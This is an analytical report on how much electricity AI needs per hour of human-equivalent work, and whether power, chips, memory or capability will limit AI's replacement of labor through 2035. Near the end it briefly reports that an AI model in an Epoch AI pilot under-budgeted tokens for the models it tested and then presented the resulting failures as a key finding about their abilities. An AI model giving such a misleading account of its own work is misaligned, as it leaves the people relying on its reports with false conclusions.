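In logarithmic terms, energy accounts for 37 to 48% of the fall in price. If the same share applies to the average 13-fold annual fall in price, the energy needed per task falls 2.6- to 3.4-fold a year. This overlaps the 2.8- to 4.5-fold range that follows from Oviedo and colleagues' estimate. A threefold fall each year is therefore a reasonable central estimate for a task AI can already do, with a plausible range of 2.5- to 5-fold. The remaining factor of about four in the price decline would come from cheaper chip time, lower profit margins and the quirks of benchmarks.

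The earlier example of how AI's total work grows assumes the same threefold rate, but much of AI's growth comes from tasks it could not do before.

### New tasks start expensive

AI usually first manages a task with the largest models, long reasoning and many failed attempts. The energy needed then falls as developers distill the model and agents learn to finish in fewer steps. Suppose a task takes 3 kWh per worker-hour-equivalent in the year AI first manages it, which is about what OpenAI's researchers use if an hour of agent time equals an hour of human work. Suppose also that this energy falls to a third each year and that AI spends equal hours on tasks of each age.

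| Years since AI could first do the task | kWh per worker-hour-equivalent | Share of the electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 68% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 2% |

The average is 1.1 kWh, and the newest quarter of the work uses two-thirds of the electricity. If AI keeps adding new tasks at this rate and dropping the oldest, the average stays at 1.1 kWh, even though the energy needed for each task falls threefold every year. The average falls only when AI does more hours of old tasks than of new ones, or when new tasks need less energy at the start than new tasks used to.

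Long reasoning increases the energy used per query, but efficiency gains can make up for it. In Oviedo and colleagues' model of a service with a billion queries a day, making 10% of them long reasoning queries raised electricity use from 0.7 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. Assuming even fairly cautious efficiency gains brought it back down to 0.8 GWh.

### Do longer tasks cost more per hour?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether the newest agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. He writes that over seven years, the number of parameters in models grew about 4,000-fold, and the number of times they ran per task grew about 100,000-fold. Together these come to a 17-fold increase a year before any savings. Over the same period, the tasks went from taking people a few seconds to taking them a few hours.

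Ord used a METR chart that shows how long a task each model could complete with a 50% success rate on a given budget. He divided the budget by the task length to get an hourly cost, and looked at two points on each model's curve: the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and the "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the tasks by only 1%.

The lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply as each model neared its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. Models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord called moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He warned that the chart covered few models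 and that some of the OpenAI prices were METR's estimates.

Ord's method probably makes agents look too expensive. METR's chart shows the most that a model could spend on each task, which has to cover the longest tasks the model completes. Dividing that budget by the length of a typical task overstates what the typical task costs. METR's records of individual runs allow a more direct calculation. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method puts the budget needed to reach tasks of that length at more than $10.

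By the same records, recent models complete tasks at the edge of their ability for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. Limiting the budget to 1/32 of the human cost barely slows the growth in the length of tasks models can complete. If human work costs $120 an hour, Ord's figure, 3% is $3.60. At Couch's rate of 75 Wh per dollar, that is about 0.27 kWh per hour of human work, well inside the range for ordinary computer work.

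These records favor AI in one respect, because models succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length, so the successful runs may not be typical. The tasks are also all software problems with clear tests. Still, the records are better evidence on the trend than Ord's reading of the chart, because they show what each run used. His point about individual models holds up better. Pushing any one model close to its limit costs much more per hour than giving it easier work.

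*Agent Economics*, a blog post, uses a simple model to explain why. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. Its success rate then halves with each additional stretch of h hours, its "half-life". For a task of T hours, the agent needs 2^(T/h) attempts on average, so the energy per accepted hour is

e × 2^(T/h)

where e is the energy for one hour's worth of attempted work. With a half-life of three hours, a three-hour task takes twice as much energy per hour as the attempt itself, a six-hour task four times and a fifteen-hour task 32 times. If AI works at 3% of the human cost per attempted hour, it stays cheaper than a person for tasks up to about five half-lives. Cutting its cost tenfold adds only 3.3 half-lives, while doubling its half-life doubles the length of task it can profitably do.

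OpenAI's October success rates suggest that this model, which assumes a constant rate of mistakes, is too pessimistic. If agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person about three hours, a constant rate would imply 21% for six-hour tasks, but OpenAI measured 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Its researchers may give agents only the long tasks they expect to go well, and agents can often correct a mistake without starting over. A person who checks the work halfway through can also save energy by stopping a failing attempt early.

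### Rebound

The rebound effect can outweigh these savings. If the energy per task falls to a third and people run four times as many tasks, total electricity use rises by a third. Epoch AI's proxies for token demand are growing about tenfold a year, which could be fast enough for this to happen.

However, past forecasts of runaway electricity use have often been wrong. Oviedo and colleagues recall a 1999 warning that the internet could use half of the American grid's electricity by 2010, but data centers' share peaked at around 2%. A 2015 projection put data centers at 8,000 TWh a year by 2030, about ten times current forecasts. Both forecasts assumed that use would keep growing but underestimated efficiency gains.

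AI differs from those cases because a company that finds agents profitable can keep adding more until it runs out of useful work, whereas people can watch only so many videos. Rebound is therefore likely to be large as long as AI work sells for much less than human work.

### How far chips can still improve

Several of these savings have foreseeable limits. Google's data centers use only 9% more electricity than the computing equipment inside them, so better cooling can save at most about 8%. The numbers used in a model's calculations can't be shorter than one bit. Epoch AI expects that models below some size won't work well as general agents, however well developers distill them. Once these savings run out, energy per task would fall mainly through improvements in chips. If chips' energy efficiency rises 40% a year, a tenfold fall would take about seven years, compared with about two years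 if energy per task keeps falling threefold a year.

Chips are still far from their physical limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat, a minimum the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) builds on this minimum to set lower bounds on the energy an intelligent system needs.

The H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation. If each operation erases around 1,000 bits, Landauer's minimum is 3 × 10^-18 joules, and the chip uses about 250,000 times that. Ordinary transistors can't get close to this minimum because random heat would flip their bits. If reliable switching takes 100 times the minimum, efficiency could still improve about 2,500-fold, or eleven doublings, which would take about 22 years at one doubling every two years.

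Both the 1,000 bits and the factor of 100 are rough assumptions, and changing either one by a factor of four shifts the answer by four years. The real limit for conventional chips is probably closer, because they also spend energy moving data along wires, which don't become much more efficient as transistors shrink. Progress has already slowed from its historical pace. Computing per watt doubled every year and a half between 1946 and 2009, according to figures that Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite.

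## How many worker-hours the available power could supply

The formula for AI's yearly hours of work starts with the power supply. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead starts with a chosen share of the world's workforce for AI to replace and estimates how much electricity that would take. Its author has a background in engineering and energy.

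### The forum model

The author worked backward from what customers pay for tokens. For one eight-hour workday, the steps are:

1. An agent uses about 12 million tokens to match the day's work.
2. At an average of $1.40 per million, the tokens cost $16.80.
3. The AI company spends about 60% of that, or $10.08, on running the service.
4. Electricity accounts for about 12% of the running cost, or $1.21.
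5. At $0.06 per kWh, roughly the industrial price in Texas, $1.21 buys about 20 kWh.

That comes to 2.5 kWh per worker-hour-equivalent, ten times the 0.25 in the one-gigawatt example.

Each input is the average of a wide range. The author used an online calculator that draws a random value for every input, multiplies them, and repeats this hundreds of times. Token use ranges from 500,000 to 70 million per workday, and the price from $0.05 to $9 per million tokens. The running cost can reach 120% of revenue, because some companies may sell below cost. A few draws combine many tokens with a high price, which raises the average to about twice the median.

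| Work done by AI | Electricity per year | Share of current world use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the world's workforce | 2,000 TWh | 6% |
| 1 billion workers | 5,000 TWh | 16% |
| The whole workforce | 20,000 TWh | 63% |
| Five times the workforce | 100,000 TWh | 310% |

The world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, so replacing a billion workers would take ten times as much electricity.

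### Why the author cut the token estimate

The first version of the post assumed 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million. A reader, Mo Putera, pointed out that SemiAnalysis's analysts get a day's work from roughly 7 to 30 million tokens at about $1 per million. Under the original assumptions, a day's tokens would cost $700, more than the $400 Putera suggested as a professional's daily pay. With the other inputs unchanged, those assumptions would also put a workday at 840 kWh, 42 times the revised figure.

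In the comments, the author proposed a new central estimate of 5 million tokens. Putera thought that was too low and suggested 15 million, and the model now averages about 12 million. The author also changed the main scenario from AI doing about 3% of the world's work to AI doing half of it, because the smaller share no longer seemed likely to strain the electricity supply.

The author kept a wide upper range for tokens per workday because analysts' tasks may be unusually easy for AI. These tasks can be split into parts, reuse the same text many times and are simple to check. Management or original research could take far more tokens per day. Tokens per workday affect the model's result more than any other input, so one good set of measurements from another kind of work could change the result substantially again.

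### Testing the price-based estimate

The forum model implies 1,680 Wh per million tokens. Couch's log gives 69 Wh and Hausfather's 53 Wh, so the model's figure is 24 to 32 times as high. Three of the model's inputs explain much of the gap.

The largest error is in the electricity cost. The author took the 12% share partly from a press estimate that a 1 GW data center costs $35 billion to build and uses $1.3 billion of electricity a year. Such a site can use at most 8.76 TWh a year, so the estimate implies a price of about 15 cents per kWh. At the forum model's 6 cents, $1.3 billion would buy 21.7 TWh, two and a half times what the site could use. Epoch AI's cost model uses a 7% share and a price of 8.34 cents, which gives 0.84 kWh per dollar of running cost, compared with 2 kWh in the forum model.

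The 60% running cost is also out of date. It comes from profit margins that AI companies reported or forecast around 2025, but Nishball and colleagues put Anthropic's margin on inference above 70% by May 2026. Anthropic's accounts also support a lower cost. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Compute of all kinds therefore cost 48% of revenue, so inference alone must have cost less.

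The model's average price of $1.40 per million tokens is higher than the $0.99 that Nishball and colleagues estimate for agent work. The table shows how the result changes with better inputs when we still assume 12 million tokens per workday.

| Inputs | Wh per million tokens | kWh per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Forum model | 1,680 | 2.5 |
| With Epoch AI's electricity share and price | 700 | 1.1 |
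| Also with a 70% margin and a $0.99 token price | 250 | 0.37 |
| Running cost of $0.16 to $0.29 per million tokens | 130 to 240 | 0.20 to 0.36 |
| Token logs | 50 to 70 | 0.08 to 0.11 |

The fourth row uses a cost estimate from a LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*. The post infers the cost of running Anthropic's Opus models from guesses about their size, so the match with the third row is weak support.

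With these corrections, the price-based method gives 0.2 to 0.4 kWh per hour, within the range of 0.03 to 0.6 kWh for ordinary computer work. It still gives two to five times as much energy per token as the logs. Some of that difference is real, since a provider's costs include chips that sit idle at night, and the logs cover only the tokens one user consumed.

Prices can also change without any change in energy use. According to CloudZero, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and cut the price of cache reads by 60% to $0.20. For SemiAnalysis's mix of tokens, these changes lower the average price from $0.98 to $0.61. In the forum model, this would appear as a 38% fall in electricity use, whether or not Opus 5.5 needs less computation.

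### What whole companies use

Couch compared his log with Anthropic's total power at the start of 2026, when the company had more than 1 GW of data center capacity and revenue of about $10 billion a year. At full draw, that capacity would use about 0.9 kWh per dollar of revenue, twelve times the 0.075 kWh per dollar in his log.

Similar checks are possible for other dates and for OpenAI. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of capacity in 2025 and annualized revenue of more than $20 billion. In an April 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW in 2025 (Quartz, 2026) and would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Steady growth between those estimates would put Anthropic at about 2.2 GW in the second quarter of 2026.

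| Company and date | Capacity | Revenue per year | kWh per dollar | If half the power goes to inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, start of 2026 | Over 1 GW | $10 billion | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | $20 billion | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | About 2.2 GW | $46 billion | 0.42 | 0.21 |

These figures assume that the data centers always draw their full capacity, so at 70% utilization they would be 30% lower. The last column uses the split in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which found that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research, including training. Even at 70% utilization, Anthropic's inference in mid-2026 would have used about 0.15 kWh per dollar, twice Couch's figure.

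Couch's log covers one person's tokens, valued at list prices. The company-wide figure also includes electricity for training, experiments, free users, spare capacity and subscribers, who may get more tokens for their money than customers who pay list prices. The energy per worker-hour-equivalent should include inference and the spare chips that support it, but not training, because the share s already excludes training.

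The forum model's inputs imply 1.2 kWh per dollar of revenue, more than the whole-company figures, even though the model covers only inference. Applying its electricity assumptions to Anthropic's $5.6 billion quarterly compute bill gives 11.2 TWh, or a constant draw of 5.1 GW. That is more power than OpenAI expected Anthropic to have at the end of the year. OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity, and Anthropic has since signed large new contracts, but OpenAI's estimate would have to be too low by more than a factor of two for the model's assumptions to be right.

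With Epoch AI's electricity share and price, the same bill implies a constant draw of 2.2 GW. Even this is probably too high, because Anthropic rents most of its computing, so its bill includes its suppliers' profit as well as their costs.

### The threshold for 2030

The forum post also estimates how few tokens AI would have to use to do half the world's work by 2030. It assumes that electricity generation grows by 1,000 TWh a year for four years and that all 4,000 TWh go to AI. In its model, using 15 million tokens per workday would take 11,000 TWh. The post describes this as close to the target and concludes that average use would have to stay around 10 million tokens per workday.

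But 11,000 TWh is almost three times the 4,000 TWh available. The model's electricity use is proportional to the number of tokens, so the limit is 15 million × 4,000 / 11,000, or about 5.5 million tokens. Ten million tokens would need about 7,300 TWh.

The assumed growth in generation is reasonable, since the IEA forecasts about 1,100 TWh a year. The assumption that AI gets all of it is not. The IEA expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, only 465 TWh more than in 2025. Half the world's workforce works about 500 billion days a year, so 465 TWh would allow 0.93 kWh per workday. How many tokens that buys depends on the energy per token:

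| Energy per million tokens | Tokens per workday that 465 TWh allows |
|---|---|
| 1,500 Wh (implied by 11,000 TWh for 15 million tokens) | 0.6 million |
| 250 Wh (corrected price method) | 3.7 million |
| 60 Wh (token logs) | 15.5 million |

Analysts' work takes 7 to 30 million tokens a day. At 2026 efficiency, the power the IEA expects would be enough for AI to do half the world's work only if the figure from the logs were right and nearly all the new data center electricity went to replacing labor.

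### What 100 gigawatts could do

EPRI and Epoch AI project 100 GW for 2030, which is 613 TWh a year at 70% utilization. If 40% of that goes to replacing labor, 245 TWh is available. The next table divides the available energy by three values for the energy per worker-hour-equivalent. Its first row uses the capacity that Epoch AI estimates all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need.

| AI capacity | Electricity for replacing labor | At 0.05 kWh per hour | At 0.25 kWh | At 2.5 kWh |
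|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 GW (end of 2025) | 74 TWh | 740 million workers | 150 million | 15 million |
| 100 GW (2030) | 245 TWh | 2.5 billion | 490 million | 49 million |
| 200 GW (2035) | 491 TWh | 4.9 billion | 980 million | 98 million |

The 2.5 kWh column is probably too pessimistic even if it is read as a whole-company figure, because training would then be counted twice, once in the energy per hour and once in the 40% share. If training were counted only once and all inference replaced labor, 100 GW would support about 120 million workers, compared with about 3.6 billion workers worldwide.

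The 200 GW in the last row is near the high end of the IEA's projections. PV Tech reports that data centers could take up to about 4.4% of the world's electricity by 2035. If total demand keeps growing 3.6% a year after 2030, that share would be about 1,760 TWh, and 200 GW of AI would use 70% of it.

Companies' plans go further. OpenAI alone wants 30 GW by 2030, Kim reports. At the end of 2025 it used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI. If it kept that share and met its target, the world would have 200 to 300 GW of AI capacity by 2030. OpenAI will more likely increase its share or miss its target.

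### How much of the power replaces labor

The 40% share is probably too high for 2026. If half of AI's electricity goes to research and training, as at OpenAI in 2025, four-fifths of inference would have to replace labor to reach that share. That is implausible for a company with around a billion users, many of whom want recipes or conversation. It is more plausible for Anthropic, since 97% of the use of its models through its programming interface shows patterns of automation, as Skeptical Science notes. The five leading AI developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, and the rest is even harder to classify.

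Anthropic's revenue gives a rough check on the share and the energy per hour together. At the forum model's $16.80 per workday, an hour of work costs $2.10. If all of Anthropic's $46 billion in annual revenue paid for accepted work at that price, its customers would get 22 billion hours, or about 10 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the 9.8 billion in the one-gigawatt example.

Given this match, the example looks like an upper limit, because many of those dollars pay for failed attempts or work nobody needed. If one dollar in five paid for accepted work, a gigawatt would supply about 2 billion hours.

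A 20% share would halve every number of workers in the table. But the share could rise. OpenAI used a smaller part of its computing for research in 2025 than in 2024, and a company that can't get more power has good reason to give its chips to paying customers.

### Combinations that make power binding

The energy AI needs per worker-hour in 2030 depends on whether efficiency improves faster than the tasks get harder. The next table covers three cases. In the first, harder tasks cancel the efficiency gains, and the average energy per hour stays the same. In the second, it falls only as fast as chips improve, about 40% more work per joule each year. In the third, it falls threefold a year until 2030 (the central estimate of the rate for tasks AI can already do) and then only as fast as chips improve. The table gives the results as shares of the 7.2 trillion hours people work each year, assuming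 that 40% of the electricity is used to replace labor.

| Energy per hour at the end of 2026 | Efficiency | 2030, with 100 GW | 2035, with 200 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 kWh | No net gain | 14% | 27% |
| 0.25 kWh | 40% a year | 52% | 5.6 times all hours |
| 0.25 kWh | Threefold a year, then 40% | 11 times all hours | Over 100 times |
| 2.5 kWh | No net gain | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| 2.5 kWh | 40% a year | 5% | 56% |
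| 2.5 kWh | Threefold a year, then 40% | 110% | 12 times all hours |

Power limits how much labor AI replaces if there are enough chips and if AI can do, and employers want it to do, a larger share of the work than the table shows. If that share were a quarter of all hours in 2030, power would be the limit in the rows with 14%, 1.4% and 5%, but not in the other three. If it were still a quarter in 2035, power would be the limit only if AI used 2.5 kWh per hour and efficiency made no net gain. If 20% of electricity went to replacing labor, power would also be the limit in the first row in 2035, where the figure drops from 27% to 14%.

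The rate at which efficiency improves matters more than the amount of power. If an hour of work takes 0.25 kWh and efficiency doesn't improve, doing half the world's work would take about 370 GW. AI's power capacity would reach that level around 2040 if it kept growing 15% a year after 2030. If efficiency improved 40% a year, the date would move up to 2030. The IEA estimates that the energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, which would make power matter even less. But it adds that agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text, so the average energy per hour of work may fall much more slowly.

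### The United States alone

The United States has far more AI power per worker than the rest of the world. It accounts for about 45% of the world's data center electricity use and only 4% of the world's working hours. At the growth rate in the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, American data centers would use about 235 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. If all of that goes to AI, the country adds about 38 GW of AI capacity to the 13 or 14 GW it had at the end of 2025, for a total of about 50 GW in 2030.

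The break-even energy is the most that AI can use per hour before power runs short:

break-even energy = P × u × s × 8,760 / hours of work to replace

With 70% utilization and a 40% share, the values for 2030 are:

| Share of working hours that AI does | World, 100 GW | United States, 50 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 kWh | 4.2 kWh |
| 25% | 0.14 kWh | 1.7 kWh |
| 50% | 0.07 kWh | 0.85 kWh |
| 100% | 0.03 kWh | 0.42 kWh |

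At 0.25 kWh per hour, 50 GW could supply two-thirds more hours than Americans work. Even at the forum model's 2.5 kWh, it could supply 17% of the hours they work. For the country as a whole, power would therefore limit how fast AI replaces labor only if AI took over a large share of work and used a lot of energy per hour.

American data centers also serve foreign customers. If those customers used half the capacity, the American break-even values would halve, and AI could still do all the country's working hours at up to 0.21 kWh each. The 50 GW available in the rest of the world would cover about 7% of its working hours at 0.25 kWh each, so in a wide rollout, power would run short there first unless American companies sold AI work abroad.

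### What these estimates leave out

About half or more of the world's work may be physical, and AI would need robots to do it. A robot that drew 500 watts on average would use 0.5 kWh per hour, twice the 0.25 kWh for computer work. If such robots worked half of all working hours, they would use 1,800 TWh a year. That is more than a year and a half of growth in the world's electricity supply, and most of it would come from ordinary sockets in warehouses, farms and homes.

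**Peak hours.** The formula counts electricity the same at every hour, but agents that work with people are busiest in office hours. If all the work that replaces labor had to happen in 50 hours a week, AI companies would have to give it nearly every chip during those hours and do their training at night and on weekends. The schedule would just fit, since 50 hours are 30% of the week and the formula assigns 28% of capacity to this work (0.7 × 0.4). Grids are also closest to their limits during some of those hours. Sending work to data centers in other time zones would help with both problems.

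According to the forum post, human workdays may be the wrong unit. They can overstate the electricity AI needs, because small specialized programs can do sorting, monitoring or searching with much less energy than a general model. They can also understate it, because cheap agents make it worthwhile to do work that employers mostly would not have hired people for, such as running many attempts in parallel, testing speculative ideas, or keeping a system watching and planning all day.

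Token use at SemiAnalysis suggests how large this extra demand could be. Its employees each use just under 5 billion tokens a month, and the company spends about 30% as much on tokens as on pay. At 60 Wh per million tokens, each employee's use takes about 3,600 kWh a year. If all 163.6 million employed Americans used tokens at that rate, they would need about 590 TWh a year, nearly as much as 100 GW of AI capacity would use in total, including training. Power could then be short worldwide in 2030 even if AI had replaced very few workers.

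## Capability, chips and adoption as rival limits

Electricity can be scarce and AI can be slow to replace workers without one causing the other. Power and chips limit how much AI can run, while capability and adoption limit how much of that AI takes over paid work. The amount of AI running and the amount replacing paid labor can have different binding constraints in the same year, and in 2026 they probably did.

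### How to tell which limit binds

| What an observer would see | Limit it points to |
|---|---|
| Chips in storage, waiting for a building with power | Power or construction |
| Finished data centers with empty racks, and chip makers sold out | Chips or memory |
| Rising rents for chips already in service | Power or chips, but not a lack of demand |
| Falling rents and chips with nothing to do | Capability or adoption |

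In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because it lacked finished buildings to put them in. By February 2026, Alphabet's Sundar Pichai was listing power, land and supply chains as constraints. The investor Tomasz Tunguz collected both remarks on his blog.

The emphasis then moved toward chips. In November 2025, TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Quarterly Earnings Takeaways Q3 2025* warned that power constraints might delay new capacity. In May 2026, its *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* attributed the cloud companies' higher spending plans partly to supply constraints, above all in memory.

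Rents for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That rules out a general glut, but a shortage of either chips or power could have raised rents. Memory prices help tell the two apart. If chips were piling up for lack of power, chip designers would eventually order less memory and its price would fall. Instead, Epoch AI reports that the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside an AI chip, spiked in early 2026. In August, IT-Online reported GlobalData figures showing that yearly profits had risen nearly fivefold at SK Hynix, almost sixfold at Samsung and fifteenfold at Micron, the main memory makers.

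High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fastest kind, is in short supply because AI already uses nearly all of it. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. They used only about 12% of the output of advanced chip factories. AI chip production can therefore grow faster than those factories expand for years, by taking capacity from phones and laptops, but its HBM supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers add production lines. Electricity is more like factory capacity, because data centers use only 1.6% of the world's supply, though a local grid that is already full has no spare power to give them.

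A worsening power shortage would also lengthen the delay between a chip's sale and its first use. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave said its installation time fell from about three months to weeks during 2025. That is weak evidence against a worsening shortage, because it comes from one company that secures sites in advance.

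Memory was probably scarcer than power for the industry as a whole in 2026, but developers waiting for power in Texas or northern Virginia would have said the opposite.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a compute crunch

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the tokens that NVIDIA's newest chips, a generation called Blackwell, could produce with the tokens people might want. It calculated the supply as follows:

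1. By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips, enough to fill about 48,000 racks. They made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.
2. Every rack runs Kimi K2.6 and gives each user at least 35 tokens a second.
3. A GB200 rack then writes about 400,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The 27,000 GB200 racks produce about 11 billion.
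4. The faster GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion. Longer inputs cut it to 6 billion (25,000 tokens) or 0.5 billion (128,000 tokens).

These chips could have served all AI use at the time. All providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, most of them input. Google processed 1.2 billion a second, of which probably only about 130 million were output.

Epoch AI's demand estimate, 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens a second, instead assumes that software engineers everywhere use AI as much as engineers at the companies that use it most. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day on AI, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million of 30 million engineers (47%) used AI daily in 2025. At 1 to 25 million output tokens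 each, they would use 14 to 350 trillion a day, or 0.2 to 4 billion a second.

Supply grows about 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, while the available proxies for demand grow about tenfold, so the ratio of demand to supply rises about 2.9-fold a year. The table shows how long the chips would meet demand at those rates if both estimates described the same starting date.

| Input per request | Supply, output tokens per second | Shortage begins if demand starts at 0.2 billion | Shortage begins if demand starts at 4 billion |
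|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | After 4.3 years | After 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | After 3.2 years | After 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | After 10 months | Already short |

Agents send longer requests, so they would run short of computing power first. But the tenfold growth includes tokens from models of every size, while the supply figure is calculated for one large model. If a small model takes over a task, the token count stays the same but the computation falls. Small models would therefore delay the shortages, though nobody knows how much of the tenfold growth comes from them. The 60% of computing power outside the Blackwell generation would also delay the shortages.

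Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing capacity to raise the price of tokens from large models. Anthropic had already shown some signs of a shortage, reducing customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarding use at other times. But in September it released Opus 5.5 at prices that cut the cost of a typical agent's tokens by more than a third. A company with far more demand than it could serve would have had little reason to do that, unless the new model was much cheaper to run. The shortage looks real but milder than the growth rates suggest.

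### Chip growth against power growth

More efficient chips need less power for the same computation, so the growth in AI's power needs equals the growth in computing divided by the growth in computing per joule. Epoch AI's figures of 3.4-fold yearly growth in computing and a long-run efficiency gain of 40% a year imply that power needs grow 2.4-fold a year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a lower figure for the latest year, 2.6-fold growth in computing measured in 8-bit arithmetic. At the same rate of efficiency gain, power needs would grow 1.9-fold.

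Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a separate estimate, using forecast shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 2025 through 2027 to work out how many chips manufacturers could build. Those chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA's benchmark result for the GB300 implies roughly 35 watts per agent, so the agents would draw about 67 GW. If chips sold before 2025 made up half of the 30 GW of AI capacity in place at the end of that year, adding them would bring the total to about 80 GW at the end of 2027.

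| Basis | Yearly growth in power | AI capacity at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing grows 3.4-fold a year | 2.4 times | 177 GW |
| Computing grows 2.6-fold a year | 1.9 times | 104 GW |
| Forecast HBM shipments | 1.6 times | About 80 GW |
| 100 GW in 2030, as EPRI and Epoch AI project | 1.3 times | 49 GW |

All three chip-based estimates are well above the path to 100 GW in 2030. If manufacturers deliver the chips and buyers can pay for them, power would probably replace memory as the limit on how much AI can run in 2027 or 2028, unless data centers get power faster than the 100 GW path assumes. OpenAI's plans are consistent with this. Its capacity grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 and then 1.9 GW, and it expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

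A shortage of money could slow chip purchases before a shortage of electricity does. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI expects total AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of its chips. Once they have most of the chips, quadrupling their computing power every year would require total spending to more than double annually, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

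Li and Bye's figures also give a rough check on the energy per worker-hour-equivalent. They estimate that the same hardware, running the most capable models day and night, could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That means 33 to 167 million agents running at once, each drawing 0.4 to 2 kilowatts. If agents work eight times as fast as people and succeed 46% of the time, accepted work that would take a person an hour uses 0.11 to 0.54 kWh, which is within the range for ordinary computer work.

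### What AI still fails to do

Epoch AI has tested leading models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 of these tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and that every result would have needed revision or rejection if a person had submitted it.

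The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that requires judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphics style.

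*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six newer models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that none met the employee standard either. These two models lead Epoch AI's own capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Eleven tasks at one research group can't represent office work in general, but the test is meant to show the gap between benchmark scores and usable work.

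Other evidence is mixed. In a test of 91 knowledge-work tasks that The Decoder covered in June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved 3%. Strong models met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could find only by combining several documents. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports faster progress on paid freelance projects. Human judges found that the newest models matched or beat a professional on substantially more projects than their predecessors did. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick (2026) says he thinks Fable 5.2 comes close to expert level on most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

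Failures like these limit automation however much electricity is available. Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks, and AI does six of them well enough. One person can produce as much as two and a half people did before, but the employer still needs that person for the other four tasks. The gain is smaller if someone also has to check and repair the AI's work.

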